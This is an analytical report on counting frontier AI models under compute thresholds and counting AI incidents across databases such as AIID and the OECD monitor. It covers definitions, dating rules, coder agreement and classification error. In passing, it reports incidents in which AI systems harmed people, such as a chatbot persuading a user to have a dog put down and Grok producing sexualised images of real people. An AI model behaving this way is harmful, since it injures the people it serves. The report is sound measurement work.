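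Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on one scale to compare models from different years, and estimated that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could be matched by one trained with 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP two years later. A tenfold cut in the threshold, such as the one in AB 1, offsets about 15 months of this progress. The sixfold rate is an average over general benchmarks, and the rate for a particular dangerous skill could be quite different.

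A legislator who wants to update a fixed threshold therefore has to choose whether to raise or lower it. The threshold has to rise about fourfold a year to keep including only the models nearest the frontier, or fall about sixfold a year to keep including every model with a given level of ability. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, after three years the first approach gives 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP and the second gives 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, almost 14,000 times less.

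Suppose we want to count the new models in the invented industry that are at least as capable as a 10^25 FLOP model from year 0. If every developer benefits equally from better algorithms, the count is 6.7 in year 0, 15.9 in year 1 and 20 in year 2. All new models qualify by year 2, whereas under a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP they don't all qualify until year 4. The number of models above a fixed compute threshold therefore rises too slowly to measure how many models could be dangerous, though it rises too fast to measure competition at the frontier.

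The disclosure also shows how estimation errors affect these counts. The previous section found that overestimating every model's compute by the same factor leaves the growth rate of compute unchanged. The same error can change the growth rate of counts above a threshold. If a tracker's estimates are all double the true values, it counts two extra models above 10^26 each year in the invented industry. The true count doubles from 4 to 8 between years 1 and 2, while the tracker's count rises only 67%, from 6 to 10. Epoch's projection of 30 may also be too high, because it extrapolates from estimates that could be too high.

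### Fixed, relative, capability and company-size definitions

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the state's definitions. The law's criteria include that developers should ideally be able to tell before training whether the law will apply, that the test should be simple, and that people outside the company should be able to verify the result. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law requires a yearly review because more companies could cross a fixed threshold over time. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

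Fixed compute thresholds do best on the first two criteria but do poorly on verification, because outside estimates of Claude's compute had generally been too high. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as a regulatory tool but say that regulators should update the thresholds and combine them with other metrics. That seems right for law. For measuring trends, a fixed threshold does little harm if the tracker also publishes its list of models, because anyone can then recalculate the count for any threshold.

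David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, makes the best-known case against a low compute threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that 10^25 FLOPs is about 100 times less than the leading models use, roughly 10^27, and that the threshold would burden smaller developers. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes Sacks writing in October that Anthropic's draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". A fixed threshold covers more new models as training runs grow, which supports the word "eventually". When the invented industry's largest run uses 10^27 FLOPs, two-thirds of its new models are already above 10^25, and the rest follow in less than two years.

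McCandlish replies that a 10^25 threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently and so has more models between 10^25 and 10^26. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. Sacks and McCandlish disagree less about the facts than it seems, because Sacks is describing how many companies will cross the threshold and McCandlish is describing how capable the models below it have become. A revenue test like the one in SB 53 addresses much of Sacks's concern, because a startup that crossed 10^25 would have only the lighter duties.

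A relative threshold gives the steadiest trend and shows how many developers are keeping up with the leader, which many readers care about. It suits law badly because a model can fall outside the threshold without becoming less dangerous. If the largest training run grows fourfold a year, a model trained with the largest run of its day falls outside a factor-of-ten band after about 20 months. The threshold also depends on the size of the largest run, which is usually secret. If a tracker overestimates that run by a factor of three, the band moves up and the invented industry's count near the frontier drops from 6.7 to 3.5.

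Even with good data, the count depends on the wording around the threshold. Epoch AI counted models within a factor of ten of the largest training run, as did Kumar and Manning. Epoch found a historical median of three such models a year and projects 11 a year by 2030 in its median scenario, while Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 a year by 2025. Epoch includes only notable models with a compute estimate, which probably explains much of the difference.

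Capability definitions are closest to what legislators are worried about. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would let a new state commission set the capability threshold (California Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). Developers can't be sure whether a model will qualify until they have trained and tested it. But outsiders can check the result, at least for publicly available models.

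A capability count rises faster than a compute count. Part of that rise is real, because cheaper training lets more developers reach a given ability, but the count also depends on the choice of tests. One candidate measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on loss. Kaplan, who responded by publishing Anthropic's figures, calls loss an excellent research tool with drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A count based on loss would miss gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

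Definitions by company size have the opposite strengths. The ballot initiative's tests include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI and more than 500 employees working on AI. Outsiders can check some of these, and the tests put the heaviest duties on companies that can afford them. Few companies qualify, so the trend is unlikely to be dramatic, and it mostly reflects business growth. A company whose revenue starts at $100 million and triples every year passes $500 million after about a year and a half, whatever its models can do. It becomes a large frontier developer only in the next calendar year, because SB 53 uses the previous year's revenue. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

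The most informative way to measure trends is to publish several of these counts from the same list of models. If the number of models above 10^25 FLOP rose but the number within a factor of ten of the frontier did not change, the frontier would have advanced while the number of competitors stayed the same. If both counts rose at similar rates, more developers would be training large models.

### If California lowers its threshold

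AB 1 would create a large break in any series of California frontier models. The April 2025 counts were 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and two with more than 10^26, a comparability ratio of about 15. In Kumar and Manning's forecasts for the end of 2028, the ratio falls to about two at both the lower and upper ends of the ranges, because models above 10^26 FLOP make up a growing share of those above 10^25.

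A single ratio therefore can't join the two series. Suppose the invented industry's regulator lowers its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 in year 3. The running total that year is 24.1 models above the old threshold and 50.7 above the new one, a ratio of 2.1. An analyst who multiplies the old total for year 1, 4.0, by that ratio gets about 8.5 and concludes that the number of models above 10^25 grew sixfold in two years. The true total for year 1 was 17.4, so the number grew 2.9-fold.

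Recalculating the counts avoids the problem, and it would be easy if the state required developers to report compute from the start for every model above 10^25, including earlier releases. The regulator could then publish the number of models above 10^26 alongside the new count for as long as needed. Without those reports, analysts would have to reconstruct the early years from outside estimates of compute, which were too high for Claude.

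## Why AI incident databases report different totals

AI incidents are harder to count than trained models because they have no clear boundaries. Editors or programs have to set those boundaries, and they do so differently for each public database. *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's AI Index, charts two of these databases. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has 362 incidents for 2025. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor averaged 326 a month in the six months to January 2026, a rate of about 3,900 a year, which is almost 11 times AIID's total.

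Most of the gap probably comes from how many events each database finds and how many records it makes of each one. The wording of the definitions can't explain a gap that large. The OECD's definition is actually stricter on one point, because it requires real harm, while AIID also counts near misses.

### What counts as an incident

In AIID, an incident is an "alleged harm or near harm event" affecting people, property or the environment, in which an AI system played a part. The editors don't rule on whether an allegation is true. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The definition covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights and some legal protections, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead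 to harm but hasn't yet is a hazard, which the OECD's monitor labels separately.

The third database, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC), began in 2019 as a private project to understand the reputational risks of AI, according to Ngo (2023) in *Technical AI Ethics*. Ngo writes that it covers incidents and controversies "driven by or relating to AI, algorithms, and automation", which includes a lot that the other two databases leave out. Ngo's examples from 2022 include Midjourney's launch of an image generator and Intel's work on software to read students' emotions on Zoom. In the same year, AIID's editors ruled that a news story about an AI "prosecutor" in China was not an incident because no harm had happened yet. Charlie Pownall of AIAAIC and others argue for a wide view in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and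 Automation Harms* (2024) because existing classifications can be narrow and often overlook what the wider public needs.

| | AIID | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near harm | Yes, if something outside the system prevented the harm | As a hazard | Probably, if reported |
| Risks with no event yet | Separate category ("issues") | As hazards | Yes, if controversial |
| Unit | An event or traceable episode | A cluster of news stories | An incident or controversy |
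| Source of entries | Submissions that human editors review | Automated news search and language models | Submissions, then a long vetting process |
| Yearly total | 362 (2025) | About 3,900 (rate to January 2026) | 260 (2021) |

AIAAIC recorded 260 incidents for 2021, the last year for which the AI Index published an AIAAIC total. AIID had fewer than 100 for the same year, so AIAAIC's count was more than 2.6 times as large.

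Near misses are harder to classify than the table suggests. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, which counts as near harm. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, the event usually doesn't count, because the safeguard worked. In the OECD's monitor, a language model classifies events and can depart from the written definition. In December 2025, Garmin's Autoland system landed a plane by itself during an emergency. OECD's *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025) shows that the model classified one article about the landing as describing an AI incident, on the grounds that the system had prevented harm. AIID's editors would probably have left it out, since the AI neither caused harm nor nearly did.

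The monitor's pipeline also affects how many records a story produces. After the news platform groups articles into events, a small language model (GPT-4o mini) discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one (GPT-4o) labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are classified as hazards. Another model then compares the event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and decides whether to merge them. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to form a separate event.

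The OECD's methodology page gives two different figures for the monitor's daily output: around 10 incidents and hazards in one place and 30 in another. Over a year, these would add up to about 3,650 and 10,950 respectively.

### Where the slopes disagree

AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor all show incidents rising, and Stanford HAI describes a "consistent and sharp increase" in both AIID and the OECD's monitor. AIAAIC's yearly count grew 26-fold from 2012 to 2021, or 44% a year, and AIID's grew more than 20-fold from 2013 to 2023, or at least 35% a year. These rates are hard to compare, partly because both series start from very few cases. AIAAIC's 26-fold growth implies only 10 cases in 2012, and if its editors had found four more that year, the growth rate would drop to 38%.

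The OECD's data show that AI incidents have risen in number but not as a share of all AI news. The home page of the OECD's monitor says the share has fallen, while *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), an OECD conference talk, describes it as stable. AIID has no comparable total for AI news, so its data alone can't show whether its 55% rise for 2025 exceeded the growth in AI news that year.

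Short-term movements can differ even more. The monitor recorded a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026. If the six-month average includes that month, the five months before it averaged about 304. In late December, an update to xAI's chatbot Grok had let people make sexualised images of real women and minors. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), an article in TIME, reports that Malaysia and Indonesia then blocked the chatbot, the UK media regulator opened an investigation, and a British minister promised to bring a new law into force. The monitor could count each of these as a new event, whereas AIID's rules would treat most of them as responses to the original incident. That may explain part of the peak, though the published chart doesn't break it down by story.

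### How AIID's editors decide what to record

The October 2026 editors' guide by Atherton and McGregor sets five questions for a new case:

1. Is there a specific event? A trend or a general criticism of a product isn't enough.
2. Is an AI system identifiable? The exact model can be unknown.
3. Did the system help cause the harm? Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it.
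4. Was there harm, or credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

If a company's AI programme leaks employee data because ordinary access controls failed, the case fails the third question. A chatbot outage that annoys thousands of people fails the fourth. A made-up legal citation that a lawyer catches in a private draft also fails, but it becomes an incident once the lawyer files it with a court.

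Editors then check whether the event is already in the database. An article is a *report*, or piece of evidence, while the incident is the editors' own summary of the event. A second article about the same event, or a later lawsuit over it, becomes another report on the existing incident. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator investigates months later, the database still counts one incident.

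A separate event can be a *variant* of an existing incident if it involves the same AI system and substantially similar causes and harms. This rule is meant to stop thousands of near-identical cases from filling the database. However, if nobody knows which system was involved, the guide advises editors to link the incidents as related instead. The system is often unknown. More than a third of the AIID incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer, and Atherton told Booth that news coverage of scams doesn't usually identify the tool used. The variant rule therefore does little to limit the number of incidents recorded for deepfake scams, one of the main kinds of incident in recent years.

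Campaigns leave the most room for judgement. A coordinated operation can be one incident, but the guide recommends separate incidents when different victims, dates, countries or methods are independently documented and "useful for retrieval". Editors can record both the campaign and an event within it. The guide says they shouldn't create a record for every post, transaction or target just to raise the total.

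An incident counts toward the year of the date that editors assign to it. Editors use the date of the harmful event when it is known. For an ongoing episode, they use the date when harm first occurred, or the earliest identifiable event in a series. If none of these dates is available, they fall back on the date of a lawsuit, recall or investigation, then on the date of the first public report, and finally on the publication date of the main source. For example, a lawsuit filed in 2026 might allege that a hiring algorithm has discriminated since 2021. The incident would count toward 2021 if the lawsuit documents a rejection from that year, and toward 2026 if it documents no rejection.

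A large share of new records can describe old events. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022), a post on AIID's blog, reports that the number of indexed incidents had more than doubled that year, and its chart reaches slightly over 400. AIID must therefore have added at least 200 records in 2022. The AI Index's 2024 edition implies only about 93 incidents for 2022, so more than half of the new records probably described events from earlier years.

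### One scam with 50 victims

In an invented case, criminals start running a deepfake video of a finance minister in November 2025 as an advertisement for a fake investment site. Fifty people lose their savings: 30 in Canada, 15 in Ireland and 5 in New Zealand. The press covers the story in four bursts, several weeks apart: the first Canadian victims in December, a retired Irish teacher who lost money in January and got a refund from her bank, a lawsuit against the social media platform in March, and an arrest in June.

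The scam easily passes AIID's five questions. The victims probably wouldn't have paid without the fake video, and their losses are harm. But the number of records depends on how the editors draw the boundaries:

| How the database treats the scam | Records |
|---|---|
| AIID: one campaign | 1 |
| AIID: the campaign and the Irish teacher's case | 2 |
| AIID: the campaign and one incident per country | 4 |
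| AIID: one incident per victim, which the guide discourages | 50 |
| OECD monitor: the model merges all four bursts of coverage | 1 |
| OECD monitor: the model merges none of them | 4 |
| OECD monitor: none merged, plus a hazard from an article warning of similar scams | 5 |
| AIAAIC: the scam | 1 |
| AIAAIC: the scam and a controversy over the platform's advertising rules | 2 |

The range for AIAAIC is a guess based on the kinds of entries it has published. AIID's editors could reasonably choose one, two or four records, and wouldn't add any for the lawsuit or the arrest. In the OECD's monitor, those two developments could account for half of the records from the four bursts. None of the databases' totals would match the number of victims, 50, which might matter most to an insurer.

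The year can vary too. AIID would date the campaign to 2025, when the video first ran, but the teacher's case to 2026. An analyst would count one incident in each year, even though the same criminals used the same video in both. AIAAIC records only the year of each incident, according to *Why We Need to Know More* (2022), a comparison of incident databases, so its data can't show monthly trends.

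Small changes in how editors treat campaigns can change the totals across the whole series. If 60 of AIID's 233 incidents for 2024 were campaigns, adding a second record for each would raise the total by 26%.

### Did AIID's rule changes leave a break?

AIID has changed its written rules at least twice. Until late 2022 it had one category, and reports that didn't qualify as incidents piled up in the review queue. McGregor and colleagues then added the *issue*, an alleged harm that hasn't yet occurred or hasn't been detected. For example, AIID had at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints, but none documented a misidentification of a Palestinian. Under the old rules, editors could either hold the reports back or treat the system's existence as the harm. The new category let them add the reports to the database without raising the number of incidents.

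The split should have had little effect on the incident count, since it mostly created a category for material that editors had been rejecting. It may have lowered the count slightly if editors had previously accepted some borderline cases to avoid losing them. Variants, which the same paper introduced, should have lowered it more. If the checkpoint system misidentified many people, every case after the first would be a variant rather than a new incident. The editors expected the launch of generative models to make the curve of incidents "soon become vertical", so they needed a way to handle repeated cases.

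The published totals show no visible break. The AI Index's 2024 edition shows a 32% rise from 2022 to 2023, compared with rises of about 55% in the next two editions. This is consistent with variants holding down the 2023 count, but later additions raised that year's total by about a fifth, so the slow growth may just reflect an incomplete count.

A break would also be hard to see because editors apply the rules in force when they enter a record, while the AI Index apparently sorts incidents by the date they happened. For example, a 2019 event added in 2027 will follow the 2026 rules. Each rule change therefore affects many years of the chart instead of producing a step.

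Version 2 of the guide, from October 2026, could raise or lower the count. It allows more incidents because a campaign and an event within it can both have records. But editors can also classify more events as variants, since their causes now need only be "substantially similar", while the 2022 definition required the same causes. Editors can still create a new incident when treating an event as a variant would hide different actors or places. By default, the guide applies to new records and ones that editors are actively revising. A scam from 2024 could therefore have one record while a similar scam from 2027 has two, until someone updates the older entry.

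Atherton and McGregor list the changes but don't give counts under both the old and new rules. Coding the 2025 campaigns under both would show how many extra records the new rules create. The 2022 split between incidents and issues also makes it easier to measure the effect of a wider definition in the future, since the issues are an archive of cases that didn't qualify as incidents.

The OECD's monitor may have a clearer break in its data in November 2024, when it switched from older machine-learning methods to language models. The OECD is now reclassifying its earlier incidents and hazards, but this can only remove cases unless it also searches the events that the old method rejected.

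### Why the editors keep the definition broad

Editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) accept these problems for reasons that have little to do with measuring trends. *Defining an "AI Incident"* compares AI with aviation, which has clear definitions of accidents and incidents, to explain why the database's rules have to develop. McGregor and colleagues wanted definitions that would work under future reporting laws and with incomplete information. They also pointed to computer security, where people can fix a known weakness before anyone exploits it.

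Atherton and McGregor warn against setting the threshold for an AI incident so high that only severe injuries qualify, or so low that every software defect does. A corrected court filing or an unjustified account suspension can count as an incident.

Analysts can also extract a narrower series from a broad archive. The AI Incident Database site has charts for all incidents and for those that meet a stricter definition from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. That definition requires an identifiable entity to have experienced harm directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. Analysts who distrust the broad count can use the stricter one, as long as coders have classified enough of the recent incidents.

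### The same year in different editions

The AI Index reports AIID's total once a year, and the total for a given year can change between editions. In the 2024 edition, *Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2024) reported 123 incidents for 2023, up 32.3% from the year before. In the 2025 edition, *Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2025) reported 233 for 2024, up 56.4%, which implies 149 for 2023, or 26 (21%) more than the previous edition reported.

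| Year of incident | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 93 (implied) | – | – |
| 2023 | 123 | 149 (implied) | – |
| 2024 | – | 233 | 233 |
| 2025 | – | – | 362 |
| Growth in the latest year | 32% | 56% | 55% |

Comparing the 123 incidents for 2023 in the 2024 edition with the 233 for 2024 in the 2025 edition gives a rise of 89%. The 2025 edition's revised 2023 count of 149 gives a rise of 56%. If the 26 extra incidents came from a wider definition, the 89% is a mistake. If they were late additions, the 56% may understate the rise, because the 2023 count had an extra year to collect late cases. The first-published figures, 123 and 233, had roughly equal time to collect them. If the 2024 count later grew by the same 21%, to about 282, the rise from 149 would also be 89%. The true growth in AIID's records for 2024 is therefore probably between 56% and 89%,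 depending on how many 2024 cases arrived late.

Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index again gives 233 incidents for 2024. Either AIID's editors made no net additions to 2024 in a year, which would be surprising after the previous revision, or Stanford HAI reused the old figure. If the current total for 2024 were 282, growth to 362 in 2025 would be 28% instead of 55%, though the 2025 total would probably rise later too. Stanford HAI says it keeps AIID as its main source because of its "reliability and stable incident records", but AIID's yearly totals have changed, even if the individual records are stable.

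AIID lets anyone download its full database, so a researcher with a copy from each January could compare different years' incident totals at the same point after each year ended, such as one month or 13 months later.

The AI Index has also changed databases. Its 2023 edition used AIAAIC and reported 260 incidents and controversies for 2021. It left out 2022 because AIAAIC's vetting takes so long, a precaution that later editions didn't take with AIID. The 2024 edition switched to AIID and reported 123 incidents for 2023. Comparing that figure with the earlier 260 would make it look as if incidents had fallen by more than half.

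Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) takes its numbers from AIID, but its title keeps the phrase "incidents and controversies" from its earlier source, AIAAIC. The chart's note also still gave a deepfake of Ukraine's president and the monitoring of US prisoners' calls as examples, both of which the AI Index's 2023 edition had listed as AIAAIC cases. The whole series comes from AIID, so the trend doesn't combine two sources, but a reader who relies on the title will think it includes controversies.

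Counts for individual companies can change without any new incidents. AIID uses shared *entity* records for the developers, deployers, harmed groups and systems in its incidents, and editors merge duplicates. If a company appears as "Acme" in 60 incidents and as "Acme Inc." in 25, with 5 incidents listing both, merging the two records gives Acme 80 incidents, a third more than before. The database's total stays the same, although it would fall if editors merged two duplicate incidents. Atherton and McGregor warn that merges can change aggregate counts when nothing has happened in the world, and tell researchers to record the date of the data they used.

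## How reliably incidents are sorted into categories

Claims about AI incidents often concern one kind of harm rather than the total. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group that runs the AI Incident Tracker, reports that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of AIID's incidents every year from 2021 to 2025. That share depends on both AIID's total and how the language model used by the tracker sorts incidents into categories.

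The "fraud" category also covers more than fraud. Its definition, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, includes AI-assisted plagiarism, blackmail and the creation of humiliating or sexual images. A surge in fake nude images would raise the "fraud" share even if nobody lost money.

### Three ways to describe one scam

AIID hosts several taxonomies, which are sets of categories with rules for assigning them. They classify different aspects of an incident, such as the invented scam from the previous section, in which fifty people lost their savings to a deepfake of a finance minister.

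The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) built its AI Harm Taxonomy to establish whether harm occurred. Coders decide whether the harm was tangible or intangible. Tangible harm is an observable injury, loss or damage, while intangible harm usually can't be observed directly and often depends on social norms. The scam is a tangible harm because the victims lost money.

Coders using the Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy record what a system was for, what techniques it used and what technical fault led to the harm. In the scam, the video generator did what the criminals wanted, so there is no fault to record. This seriously limits the taxonomy's use for measuring trends, since MIT's model tags about half of all incidents as intentional.

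The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, has two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI was the main cause, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven domains, such as misinformation or malicious actors, divided into 24 subdomains (23 until 2025). The scam would probably be classified as human-caused, intentional and post-deployment, in the fraud subdomain.

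Even deciding whether a human or an AI caused an incident can be hard. AIID's copy of the MIT labels covers 988 incidents, of which 416 are labeled intentional. Only 281 are labeled as caused mainly by a human and 8 by neither a human nor an AI, so at least 127 intentional incidents must be labeled as caused by an AI. Some of these labels may fit the definitions, for instance if a company deliberately built a deceptive system. But a coder could reasonably blame either the criminal or the software for a deepfake, and that choice affects the share of incidents attributed to people, which the tracker reports is rising.

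### Where coders get stuck

In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed the database's more than 750 incidents and two taxonomies used to classify them, CSET (applied to 214 incidents) and GMF (applied to 188). They looked for incidents that were hard to handle under the editing rules, grouped the difficulties into themes and examined how each taxonomy dealt with them. Several of the reviewers had worked on the database or the taxonomies for years, so the review is a good guide to what goes wrong, but it doesn't measure how often each problem occurs.

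Cause is hard to establish because nobody can observe whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. The extent of harm can be just as unclear. Paeth and colleagues couldn't identify a clear start or end to the harm in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. In another case, YouTube's recommendations allegedly showed election fraud content mostly to people who already doubted the result, which may have harmed society without harming any identifiable person.

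Severity is hard to rate when harms are intangible, because coders often can't tell whether the harm occurred or merely could have. Technical details are also frequently missing, since most of AIID's evidence comes from the press. Paeth and colleagues point out that mandatory reporting would help only partly. A developer may not know how a customer modified its system, and logs may have been lost or destroyed.

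CSET reduced disagreement between coders by repeatedly revising its definitions, examples and questions. Some disagreement remained, partly because coders bring their own cultural and personal experience to the work. GMF coders save the passage that supports each label, write down their reasoning, and mark the label as "known" or "potential". The last step seems the most useful for studying trends, because an analyst can plot a trend with only the known labels and again with all of them to see whether it depends on the uncertain ones.

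### How often coders agree

Raw agreement between two coders can look high just because most incidents don't belong in a given category. Researchers therefore use Cohen's kappa, or the related Krippendorff's alpha, which correct for chance:

*Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

Kappa and alpha are both 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders each put 10% of incidents in a rare category and agree on 88% of all incidents. They would agree on 82% by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa is only 0.33. They agree on a quarter of the incidents that at least one of them put in the category. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which compares human and machine coding on material from earlier studies, found the same pattern in real data. In four studies where fewer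 than 14% of the labels were positive, coders agreed more than 85% of the time but alpha was below 0.45.

Only a few studies from 2025 and 2026 report such figures for AI incidents:

- Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 incidents involving children, mostly from the OECD's monitor, and measured agreement on a random 150.
- Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, asked people and a language model whether incidents matched a narrow question. One question was about injuries from autonomous vehicles and the other was about chatbots.
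- MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers with AI research backgrounds classified ten AIID incidents, and eight models did the same.
- Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, labelled how companies, courts and others responded to incidents, which is a different task from labelling the incidents.

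| Study | What coders judged | Between people | Between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Harm category | 0.73 (alpha) | – |
| | Failure mode | 0.67 (alpha) | – |
| | Whether to flag a plausible worst case | 0.58 | – |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Match with the vehicle question | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| | Match with the chatbot question | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Severity of harm | 0.31 | Higher for several models |
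| | Risk level under the EU AI Act | 0.56 | Below 0 for four of eight models at first |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | Type of response | 0.76 | 0.84 and 0.88 |

Jiao and colleagues cite the usual convention that an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, while one from 0.67 to 0.80 supports only tentative ones. None of the figures for agreement between people reaches 0.80. Their coders disagreed most over neighbouring categories, such as improper use and malicious use, a distinction that any claim about rising misuse relies on.

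People can agree well on easier questions. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted outages of AI services into four root causes, and a repeat labelling of 31 outages gave a kappa of 0.89. The low agreement on public incidents probably comes from news reports that give little detail and from overlapping categories.

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) had two authors code 499 incidents and resolve every disagreement by consensus, but their methods section doesn't report how often the two agreed. Where a report didn't establish whether harm had occurred, they assumed it had. For example, when a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as though the advice had been wrong. The rule is consistent, but another team could easily choose a different one and get different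 totals.

In the study by Mengesha and colleagues, the model agreed with people more overall than people agreed with each other. They call this a sanity check because it rests on a handful of pairs of raters, one model and one run. One model–human pair agreed perfectly on the chatbot question, which they suspect happened because the rater had seen the model's labels. But on whether a vehicle incident involved the relevant kind of harm, the model's agreement with people was 0.51, compared with 0.80 between people.

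### What misclassification does to a trend

An agreement score doesn't show whether errors push a category up or down. For that, an analyst needs two error rates, the share of true cases that the classifier catches and the share of other incidents that it wrongly includes:

*Apparent share = true share × share caught + (1 − true share) × share wrongly included*

| True share | Share caught | Others wrongly included | Apparent share |
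|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 5% | 6.7% |
| 2% | 90% | 2% | 3.8% |
| 4% | 90% | 5% | 8.4% |
| 30% | 90% | 5% | 30.5% |
| 30% | 90% | 2% | 28.4% |

If a classifier catches 90% of the incidents that belong in a category and wrongly includes 5% of all other incidents, a category that truly makes up 2% of incidents appears to make up 6.7%. Only about a quarter of the incidents placed in the category belong there. If a better classifier wrongly includes only 2% of other incidents, the category appears to shrink by 44% even though its true share hasn't changed. The same improvement lowers the apparent share of a category that truly makes up 30% of incidents by only 7%. A change of classifier therefore affects the published trend in a common category like fraud much less than the trend in a rare one.

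If the error rates stay the same, misclassification can distort the size of a trend but not its direction. In the table, the true share doubles from 2% to 4%, but the apparent share rises by only 25%.

Incidents wrongly included in a category come mostly from similar categories, so these errors increase as those categories grow. Suppose a model labels a fifth of political deepfakes as fraud. If political deepfakes go from 5% to 15% of all incidents, the apparent share of fraud rises by two percentage points even if its true share hasn't changed.

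Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had three language models vote on how to sort 6,639 records, most of them from software vulnerability databases, into 20 risks. The share of correct labels ranged from 93% for the best categories to 13% for attacks on vector and embedding systems, which store text as numbers so that software can search it. The models often mistakenly put general data problems in that category.

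Anyone who knows the error rates can reverse the formula:

*True share = (apparent share − share wrongly included) ÷ (share caught − share wrongly included)*

With an apparent share of 6.7% and the correct error rates, this correction gives 2%. But if the analyst assumes that the classifier wrongly includes 4% of other incidents instead of 5%, the result is 3.1%, more than 50% higher. Lambros and Wilson corrected their counts with a fuller version of this method that carries the uncertainty through to the results. The range of positions that some risks could hold in their ranking then spanned ten or more places.

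### What changed in the MIT tracker

In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) describes how he built the tracker. A language model first read all the reports on an incident, summarised it and assigned the causal and domain categories. It then rated severity from a structured list of harms, without the original articles, because their commentary had led to errors. Mylius used "the latest version of Claude Sonnet", so the classifier could change whenever Anthropic released a new one. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 the month after he wrote this, and the tracker was running on it in June 2026.

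The published findings have changed as well:

| | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | about 1,217 (implied) | 1,600 |
| Types of harm rated for severity | 10 | 13 |
| "Unacceptable" risk under the EU AI Act | 3% | 5% |
| "High" risk under the EU AI Act | 35% | 26% |
| Subdomains with a clear yearly rise | Fraud; false or misleading information | Fraud |

The new types of harm are psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the pipeline has classified every AIID incident on the 13-part scale, so old records must have been reprocessed, at least for severity.

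The figures for high risk suggest that the model relabelled old records there too. The earlier version of MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* put 426 incidents, or 35% of the total, in the malicious actors domain, which implies a total of about 1,217. High-risk incidents were also 35%, or about 426. In the current version they are 26% of 1,600, or 416. The number of high-risk incidents therefore fell slightly while the database grew by almost 400. Unless some old incidents changed category, hardly any of the new ones can have been high risk, even allowing for rounding, and that is implausible.

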